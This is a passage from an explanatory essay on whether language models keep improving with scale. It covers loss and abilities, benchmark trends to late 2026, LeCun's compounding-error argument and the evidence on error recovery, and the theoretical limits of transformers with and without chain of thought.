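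Chinchilla also showed that developers can scale a model in quite different ways with the same amount of computation. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended that a developer with ten times the computation use 5.5 times the weights and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about three. They trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind had used for Gopher, which had four times as many weights and was trained on about a quarter of the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, over seven points more than Gopher.

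### Which abilities come with a lower loss

Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher also shows how loosely loss and abilities can be connected. Chinchilla predicted text better in all 19 collections that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, including a set of mathematics problems. It scored 67% on the exam's conceptual physics questions, against Gopher's 49%, but 32% on college mathematics, against Gopher's 37%. A five-point difference on one small subject could be chance, so this isn't evidence that better prediction made the model worse at mathematics. But the same overall improvement in loss came with a large gain in one subject and none in the other, and the formula doesn't predict which subject would improve.

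Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has made the most detailed recent case that loss tracks intelligence. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which he published on 22 November 2026, describes the trained base model as a compressor. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent, because a program can store a token in fewer bits when the model assigns it a higher probability. He thinks prediction creates most of the model's intelligence, and methods such as reinforcement learning then bring it out.

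Pachocki released figures for log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4, which could use a chain of thought productively, scored about 0.91. What he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and they started solving the problems one after another when the company moved to a model at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model.

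These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's partly because they come from different text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures them on code from its internal codebase that it keeps out of training. Code is more predictable than prose, and the number also depends on how text is split into tokens. These differences make it hard to compare companies, as Microsoft's AI chief objected. Researchers at Google DeepMind noted that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports both objections.

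OpenAI's figures support a weaker claim than the one Pachocki draws from them. They show that large gains in ability came with small gains in prediction, as Sutskever's argument would lead us to expect. But Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses afterwards, and he acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance where they would appear. He expects more abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.7, and says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. The case would be much stronger if he could name an ability and the loss at which it would appear, and it then appeared there.

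### The record to late 2026

Tests of abilities show rapid and sustained progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in December 2024, and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch's page on that model. Progress has been faster since the spring of 2024, continuing at about 14 to 16 points a year. The points have no absolute meaning, so no score on the index corresponds to AGI.

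The newest models had not obviously broken the trend by the end of November. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index. After trying the new Astra, he concluded in *AI #197* that it was more intelligent but had become less useful in many ways, a change that an index of test scores can fail to reflect. He mostly kept using an older Claude model.

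The rise in mathematics was steeper. FrontierMath is Epoch's set of original, unpublished problems, and Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are intended to be research-level. When Epoch launched the 50-problem tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated.

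Those two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correct answer to a faulty problem can be marked wrong, so the early score may have been too low. But even if the same share of Tier 4 problems was faulty, and the 2025 model had answered all of those correctly, it would still have solved less than half of the set, so most of the gain must be real. Other measures also rose, including the length of tasks models can complete and their scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

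This is good evidence against the view that language models had already stopped improving. It's less clear why they improved. A model may do better on FrontierMath because it predicts better, but also because it had more reinforcement learning on mathematics, reasons for longer, or can run a program to check a calculation. Between 2023 and 2026, developers added all of these and also found better training methods. The index and the test measure the combined result.

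OpenAI's own perplexity graph shows little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He infers that most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and from post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after the initial training on text. The 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on Epoch's index came in that period. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki himself lists as a limitation of perplexity that a chain of thought greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

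The flat stretch might be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, suspects that the measurement produced the curve's shape. thezvi doubts this, though there was little held-out text.

Other evidence from the period supports his reading. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a much bigger model. It disappointed many people, which added to doubts about scaling, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* GPT-5, released six months later, used less training computation than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was under commercial pressure and chose to put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model, because doing the same with a larger one would have needed more time, experiments and high-quality data. GPT-5's success therefore shows how much post-training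 could add at that point, but not that a larger base model would have been no better with the same post-training.

The base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's loss fell steeply during 2026. The results in research mathematics came in this later period, so better prediction may have contributed to them, along with other changes. Measuring its contribution would require giving base models with different losses the same post-training and the same time to reason, then comparing what they can do. OpenAI could presumably run this experiment, and the results would be more informative than another point on the loss curve.

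Prediction may still supply the raw ability, and post-training might only bring it out, as Pachocki believes. But the claim that prediction with enough computation is sufficient by itself has lost much of its support, because the people best placed to test it got more from adding other methods.

### What more scale costs

Critics also object that even if scaling laws hold, the gains don't justify the computation, because they shrink as the computation multiplies. With the published constants, halving the second term of the formula takes 7.7 times as many weights, and halving the third takes 12 times as many tokens. Training computation grows roughly with the product of weights and tokens, so halving both terms takes about 90 times as much computation. With the refitted constants, the figure is 49 times, and halving both terms again would take about 2,400 times the original amount.

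This would be decisive if gains in a model's value shrank in step with its improvements in loss. Pachocki instead expects smaller improvements to correspond to larger increases in intelligence as the loss approaches its floor. The history from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76 is at least compatible with this. But he also says the floor is unknown, so nobody can tell how close the models are to it or how long these increases could continue.

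The formula also assumes that the training method stays the same. A better method gets a lower loss from the same computation, as Chinchilla did by dividing its budget differently. Developers also don't have to aim for the lowest loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per weight minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect many users often train a small model on far more text than this ratio suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run. By the refitted formula, a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would have a loss of about 2.02, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.97. It would take around 20% more computation than Chinchilla to train, but only about a ninth as much to produce each token.

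Prices reflect such improvements. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the prices of running benchmarks over time and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition, they attributed about a factor of three a year to better algorithms. They also found that much of the progress on the hardest benchmarks came from using more expensive models. Both trends are consistent with a power law whose constants keep improving, so that any given level of performance quickly gets cheaper but the best available still costs more. The falling price of existing abilities is therefore not evidence that new ones will be affordable.

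The supply of training text has to grow along with the hardware. In a 2023 conversation with Sutskever, Huang mentioned an estimate that the world had 4 to 20 trillion useful tokens of text. Sutskever thought there was probably more than people realised, and he has been right so far, since LeCun put the training text of a large model at about 30 trillion words in his debate with Brown. But Sutskever also told Patel that the text would run out one day and developers would then need other ways to improve their models. He added that hardware was "just not an issue" for the ideas he wanted to try. Faster chips can't increase the supply of human writing, but developers can use them to generate synthetic text.

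In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training computation and performance has become highly uncertain and is changing fast. She points out that small recent models often outperform much larger older ones, and that scaling laws predict loss far more reliably than performance on actual tasks. Her point about scaling laws fits the evidence from Chinchilla and OpenAI. Her point about small models shows that size is a bad way to compare models from different years, but it doesn't show whether size still matters, because a small new model benefits from better methods and data, and sometimes from training on a larger model's answers. Testing whether size matters requires comparing models of different sizes made with the same methods. "Death" also looks premature because OpenAI's base models started to improve again in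 2026. The company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, but its published figures don't show how much each contributed.

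## Whether errors accumulate with length

LeCun's best-known objection to language models is the *compounding-error* argument. A model that produces an answer one token at a time has some chance of going wrong at each token, so he argues that a long enough answer is almost sure to be wrong.

### LeCun's calculation

All possible answers to a question form a tree that branches at every token, and the correct answers form a smaller tree inside it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, uses e for the probability that any given token takes the answer out of the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if every token stays inside, so

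P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, or one bad token in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time. At 10,000 tokens the figure is about 0.005%. The chance of a correct answer drops to one half at about 0.69/e tokens, which here is 693. To be right half the time at 10,000 tokens, a model would need an e of about 0.00007, or one bad token in 14,000.

LeCun's slide calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a thread reposted on the Japanese-language page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can reduce the per-token error rate e but said it cannot eliminate the problem. He wanted models that are fluent without being autoregressive, and he favors energy-based models.

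Halving the per-token error rate, e, doubles the length a model can manage at any given success rate. With e at 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the success rate falls to 37% at 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000. Razied, a defender of LeCun quoted in the forum post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, thought this too little gain for what would be "a truly outstanding feat". Whether it is too little depends on how often developers can repeat the halving.

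The algebra is correct, so the dispute is over its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, names three: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and a model that has gone wrong never recovers. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". According to PPC Land, he added "assuming independence of errors" to his slides for a New York University seminar in September 2025 but kept the same conclusion.

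### Error rates that vary

Without a constant e, each token has its own error rate, eₜ, which is the chance that it goes wrong when everything before it is right. The answer is then correct with probability

(1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

Uneven error rates by themselves make little difference to the chance that a whole answer is correct. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 20 real decisions, each with a 5% chance of error, and the other 980 tokens have no chance of error. The average error rate is 0.1% per token, and the answer is correct 36% of the time, almost the same as if every token had that average rate.

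Whether the error rate changes as the answer gets longer matters much more. Suppose the first token has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, the second 1/9, the third 1/16 and so on. Even an endless answer would then be right half the time, although every token has some chance of being wrong. Nobody has shown that real models behave like this. In principle, though, an error rate above zero makes long answers fail only if it also stays high enough as the answer grows. The rate can also rise with length, which would make long answers less likely to be right than under LeCun's formula.

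Dropping the assumption that errors are independent can change the result even more, because errors can then cluster in some answers and leave others clean. Suppose a model never errs on half the questions it gets and errs at a rate of 0.002 per token on the other half, for an average rate of 0.001. With answers of 10,000 tokens, it gets all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong. It is therefore right 50% of the time, while the formula with the average rate gives 0.005%.

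LeCun's conversation with Fridman suggests that he thinks real errors cluster on unfamiliar questions. When Fridman asked whether the training data might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun said no, because developers can't prepare a model for every question. He said that swapping a few words of a prompt into another language can be enough to produce nonsense. He may be right, but the errors of a model with this weakness would depend on how familiar the question was rather than on how long the answer was.

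### Recovery

The assumption that matters most is that a model never recovers. Take a model that is either on track or off track at each step. If it is on track, it goes off with probability 0.01. If it is off track, it gets back on with probability 0.2. Writing sₙ for the chance of being on track after n steps,

sₙ₊₁ = 0.99 sₙ + 0.2 (1 − sₙ)

In the long run, the model goes off track as often as it returns, and the chance that it is on track settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%. On average, it stays on track for 100 steps, then spends five steps off it. The chance is about 95% after 1,000 steps and remains so after a million. Without recovery, the same error rate would reduce it to 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000.

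*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which LeCun's slide cites, includes recovery in one of its proofs. The proof considers a model that applies the same operation repeatedly, with error rate ε and a chance of at most c of recovering from a mistake. In the long run, the model is right at most c/(c + ε) of the time, which is the same 95% for the numbers above. But the proof assumes that c is far smaller than ε, because in its setting a model recovers only by luck. For instance, if a running total is wrong, the model needs a second mistake that happens to cancel the first. With c at 0.0001 and ε at 0.01, the limit is 1%.

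The same formula can give 95% or 1%, depending on whether a model corrects its mistakes. Razied gave a reason to expect that it won't. A model trained on human text learns to continue text that people wrote. If it is analysing a chess game and wrongly writes that the queen was captured, it continues as if the queen were gone, and its text becomes less and less like its training data. Researchers who train robots to copy experts know this problem well, because an expert's demonstrations rarely include the situations that a clumsy learner gets into. Razied thought a language model would need a collection of its own mistakes, with corrections, many times the size of the internet.

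Another commenter answered that models already correct themselves when they reason in writing, by finding the flaw in a wrong answer and replacing it. The chance of error rises and then falls, so errors don't simply pile up. This was a good reply even in 2023, and it is a better one now that developers train models by reinforcement learning on their own attempts. A model trained this way works from text that contains its own mistakes and gets a higher reward when it recovers from them, so nobody has to write out the corrections.

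A defender of LeCun in the same discussion then argued more mathematically that if a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writing, its output becomes exponentially less likely to be something people would have written as it gets longer. That is correct, but unlikely text need not be wrong. An author who uses "also" slightly more often than everyone else will eventually produce a text that nobody else would plausibly have written, and it may contain no errors. The real worry is that the model predicts worse on unfamiliar text, and only experiments can show how much worse.

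Outside checks also help a model recover from errors. If a proof checker rejects a step, the model can go back and try another. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a verifier. He proposes plotting success against length and testing whether the formula or a two-state chain fits better, though his post reports no results.

Recovery is most useful when only the final answer counts, because false starts in the model's reasoning do no harm if it ends up with the right answer. If every statement has to be right, 95% accuracy isn't very good, because a document of 1,000 statements would contain about 50 wrong ones unless the model went back and revised it. Some errors are also irreversible, such as sending money to the wrong account or deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in a hundred is of this kind, the model in the example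 makes an irreversible one about every 10,000 steps, and has a 50% chance of making at least one in the first 7,000 or so. LeCun's formula still holds for such tasks, with e as the much smaller rate of irreversible errors.

### Multiplication and puzzles

The experiments of Dziri and colleagues are now dated, but they show how errors compounded in the models of 2023. The researchers tested models on three kinds of problem with many dependent steps: multiplying long numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. GPT-4 multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to near zero as the problems grew.

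Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problem sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, and training it on written-out intermediate steps gave the same result. When they checked each step separately, correct operations on numbers that were already wrong were usually more common than new mistakes, as one would expect if errors compound.

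On four-digit by two-digit multiplication, 82.3% of the model's correct final answers followed working that contained at least one mistake. Dziri and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had memorised answers instead of calculating them. If they are right, the model's answers came only partly from its written steps, so counting errors in those steps is a weaker guide to how it reached its answers than it seems.

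Two years later, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran a similar test on reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), they gave models four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The researchers ran 25 samples per model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

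A sudden collapse could come from a small constant error rate as well as from a limit on what the models can reason about. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the chance of finishing without a mistake. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 8 disks 77% of the time, 10 disks 36% and 12 disks 2%. Its success rate would drop sharply when plotted against the number of disks, even though it is as accurate on the last move as on the first.

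Two other findings don't fit a constant rate. Near the collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. In terms of the two-state chain, the recovery rate also fell as the puzzles got larger. In medium-sized puzzles the models often found the right solution after trying wrong ones, but in large ones they tended to settle on an early wrong answer and spend the remaining tokens on it.

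*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but isn't hard, because each move is a trivial decision. In preliminary tests, several of the same or similar models wrote a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although the solution itself has 32,767 moves. The program is a textbook example, so writing it doesn't show much reasoning, but it does show a practical way around compounding errors. A model that can write and run code makes a few hundred choices that could go wrong and leaves the thousands of routine steps to a computer, which almost never makes a mistake in them.

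Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. One was a river crossing in which pairs of people share a small boat and some combinations may not be left together. The Apple team had used a boat for three, which makes the puzzle impossible for more than five pairs, so the models could not have solved those versions. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs, which can take 200 correct moves. It had far more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where there are few ways to succeed. Length was clearly not the main source of difficulty in this puzzle.

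The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. To test whether the models had simply run out of room to write out their answers, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, continuing each time from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks on. They mostly went back and forth between positions without breaking any rules or making progress, a kind of failure that the formula leaves out. The tests used one model and ten trials per size, so they are better at ruling out lack of room as the explanation than at showing the size at which models start to fail.

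### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned LeCun's formula around. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p

If every step must be right and errors are independent, a model has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The rise from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible. So the small improvements in loss that scaling brings could matter more than they seem to, if they make each step more reliable.

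They then tested the assumptions on a task that needs almost no reasoning. The model is given a list of common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up the value and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

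Sinha and colleagues tested looking up and adding separately, and the models did each almost perfectly, so the errors came from having to do both while keeping track of the total. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even though the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

To find out why accuracy dropped, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that either all of them were correct or a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in large and small models alike. They call this *self-conditioning*. A model given a record full of mistakes makes more of them, much as next-token training would lead us to expect.

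This is direct evidence that errors are not independent, and it counts in LeCun's favour because one mistake makes the next more likely. This effect can't explain a model's first mistake, because the record contains no errors before it, but it does make recovery harder.

However, the Qwen3 models did not show the effect when they reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for success instead of continuing the pattern, or that the models may have worked out each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context. The reasoning rarely referred back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation, and removing old turns from the context helped ordinary models too. Telling a model to check its earlier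 work did not solve the problem, because the model made mistakes while checking and used up its context sooner.

Without reasoning, even models with hundreds of billions of weights could add up no more than about six words in a single turn. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's error rate was constant and its errors were independent, it made about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. Majority voting helped only slightly.

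Sinha and colleagues also examined published records of AI agents failing at tasks more realistic than adding up numbers. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, looked like self-conditioning. In one case, an agent kept rewording a search and paging through irrelevant results. They classified the runs by hand and looked only at runs already known to have failed, so their findings show that the pattern occurs outside the laboratory task but not how often it ruins a run that would otherwise have worked.

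### The length of tasks that models finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. The *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Over the whole period since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every seven months. Since 2024 it has doubled faster, every 89 days by the January figures or roughly every four months by later estimates.

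Toby Ord connected these horizons to the error rate in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning the same chance of failing for good in each minute of the task, measured by how long a human would take. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens and unrecovered failures in place of errors. GPT-4's horizon implies an 18% chance of failure per minute of human work, GPT-5's about 0.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6's about 0.1%.

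The same assumption shows how much shorter a task has to be if the model must be reliable:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | With a 50% horizon of 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 32% | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 15% | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 1.4% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 1 minute |

A model that has a 50% chance of completing a day and a half of work is therefore far from reliable enough for an employer to leave it unsupervised for a morning.

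The measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is somewhat wider than a constant hazard implies. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's assumption would put the 80% horizon at 19 minutes. We would see a wider gap if some tasks were much harder for the model than their length suggests, so that it failed those early and did better than expected on the rest. The constant hazard is a useful approximation, but errors seem to cluster. Ord also noticed that human success fell more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hazard, perhaps because people are better at repairing their mistakes.

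The 80% horizon has also been growing quickly, doubling every 4.2 months according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). The improvement is therefore not confined to tasks on which models succeed only half the time.

The latest figures are the least certain. In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported a correction that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, including some in the January table. That is about a third of a doubling, and the horizon doubled nearly eight times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so the trend still holds. The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. In May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It also described its June figures for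 GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. With these tasks, METR can no longer tell how fast the best models are improving.

### How low the error rate can go

Under Ord's assumption, the rate of unrecovered failures per minute of human work fell by a factor of about 200 between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6. METR's horizons don't show how much of this came from making fewer mistakes and how much from repairing more of them. They also don't give e per token, because two models may write very different amounts of text for the same hour of human work. But they count against LeCun's conclusion from his formula that these systems need to be redesigned. In three years, systems that still write one token at a time went from tasks of a few minutes to tasks of many hours.

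They do not show whether the error rate can reach zero, and no test could. If a model completes 300 tasks without failure, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%. We can also expect some error to remain because every token has a probability above zero, so a random choice can always land on a bad one. Developers can prevent this by having the software always take the most probable token, but the model then gives the same answer every time, even if that answer is wrong.

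People don't have a failure rate of zero either, so it is more useful to ask how much further a model's rate has to fall for a given job. If a model starts from a 12-hour horizon and has a constant hazard, its failure rate would need to halve more than seven times for it to complete a year-long project, or about 2,000 working hours, half the time. The rate would need to halve another six times for the model to complete the project 99% of the time. Developers halved the rate nearly eight times in the three years after GPT-4, mostly on tasks that a computer could score. Recovery helps less on work where mistakes are hard to detect or impossible to undo, and it is much less certain that the failure rate on such work will keep falling as fast.

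## What can be computed one token at a time

Even a model that never made a careless mistake would fail at problems that need more computation than it can do. Critics argue that language models have this limit built in, because they spend the same amount of computation on each token however hard the question is. If a model has to answer in a single word, it uses about as much computation to say whether Paris is in France as to say whether White can force a win at chess.

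A language model's attention covers all the text so far, so a token late in a long conversation takes more arithmetic than an early one. But the number of blocks in the model stays the same, and each needs the output of the one before it. So although the model can do an enormous amount of arithmetic in parallel within a block, the number of steps it can do in sequence before producing a token is fixed.

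### Tracking swaps

Suppose five cups stand in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first and third gives CBADE, then swapping the second and fifth gives CEADB, and then swapping the first and second gives ECADB. A patient person can follow any number of swaps by keeping track of the current order.

A network that must answer immediately has to get through the whole series of swaps within its fixed number of blocks. It can combine the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, all in parallel, and then keep combining the results in pairs until one remains. A thousand swaps take ten rounds this way, and a million take twenty. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the series, so a long enough series needs more rounds than the network can fit in its blocks.

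In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this task in which each instruction rearranges all five items. Without a chain of thought, the models mostly scored about 20%, no better than picking one of the five at random. Models that wrote out the arrangement after each instruction did well.

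Writing out the steps also gives a model more to learn from. To control for this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate arrangements without feeding them back in as text. These models did consistently worse, especially when they had few blocks, so the extra training information can't explain the result. The control models did well at moderate lengths on a different task, adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by seven. That fits the theory, because a network can do this sum in parallel.

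### The limit on answering at once

Theorists describe the limit in terms of circuits, which are networks of simple gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its input. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps that must run one after another.

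*TC0* is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't depend on the length of the input. Each gate can take any number of inputs, but the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Even with these limits, the circuits can add up a long list of numbers and multiply or divide very large ones.

A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0, according to results surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). The usual proof translates each block into a small circuit and stacks these circuits. Since the number of blocks is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. The circuits use majority gates to compute the averages that attention takes over the text.

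The result depends on how precisely the transformer calculates. It assumes that the bits used for each number grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. An input of a million tokens would need some multiple of 20 bits, and 20 bits are enough to give every position its own number. Unlimited precision would make a transformer more powerful, but no chip has it. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, and with a fixed number of bits, a transformer can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. These circuits can't even tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

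Li and colleagues point out that earlier proofs of the TC0 limit also assumed the transformer adds up a long sum exactly and rounds once at the end, whereas real hardware rounds after every addition. They proved the limit with realistic rounding for numbers with a fixed decimal point, but left it open for the floating-point numbers that models use, when the precision of those numbers grows with the input.

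Theorists have proved that tracking swaps lies outside AC0. Most believe it also lies outside TC0, but nobody has proved this. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that, as far as anyone knows, TC0 could contain every problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. So the claim that no transformer can track arbitrarily many swaps in a single pass rests on a conjecture, although a very plausible one.

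The limit is also about inputs of unlimited length. A model with 80 blocks may well have room for the twenty rounds of pairing that a million swaps take, if training could find the method. Real models fail on much shorter inputs. In the running-total test of Sinha and colleagues, even very large models without reasoning could add up only about six words in a single turn. Addition is in TC0, so the theory doesn't explain this failure. The models hadn't learned to do it, or couldn't do it reliably.

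### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought gets around the limit because each token the model writes goes back in at the first block, so the next pass can start from what the last one worked out. In the cup problem, the model can write CBADE after the first swap and then apply just one more swap to get CEADB. A model that writes a thousand tokens can do a thousand passes, each using the results of the earlier ones. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares chains of thought with networks that loop internally, which gain extra steps without writing them out.

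The tokens have to record intermediate results that later steps can use. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model wrote a row of dots before its answer, as many as it would have needed to write out its reasoning, and did no better than when it answered directly. The dots gave it more computation but no record of what it had worked out. For the same reason, an explanation that a model writes after its answer doesn't improve the answer.

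Li and colleagues proved that a transformer can imitate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens, one for each gate. At each step, it looks up which gate comes next, uses attention to fetch the values of that gate's inputs from the text, and writes the gate's output as a 0 or 1. This works even if the transformer computes with fixed numerical precision. The proof specifies the weights directly and allows a different network for each input length, so it shows that such networks exist but not that training would find them.

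How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length compared with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out most of the following picture:

| Tokens written for an input of n tokens | If n is 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | Little or nothing more |
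| About n | 1,000 | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking swaps |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as some fixed power of the input length. It includes finding a route through a network of one-way streets and solving systems of linear equations.

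A very short chain adds little because a shallow circuit can get the same result without it. As Li and colleagues explain, ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 sequences, so the circuit can try them all at once and keep the one in which every token follows correctly from the ones before it. With a thousand tokens, there are far too many sequences to try.

Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention can pick out exact positions and ignore the rest. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that later work extended the result in the table's last row to the softer attention of real models. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (November 2026), Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran covered the cases between the table's rows. They proved that once a chain is at least as long as the input, even slightly faster growth in its length lets transformers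 solve more problems. For example, they can solve some problems with n^1.01 steps that they can't solve with n. Longer chains therefore keep helping, however high the power of n.

These chains can take a lot of time and computation. In the earlier example, a single H100 chip could generate at most 48 tokens a second for one user. At that speed, a chain of n² tokens takes almost six hours for a question of 1,000 tokens and 24 days for one of 10,000. Each new token also attends to all the earlier ones, so a chain ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much computation for attention. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

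### Text as memory

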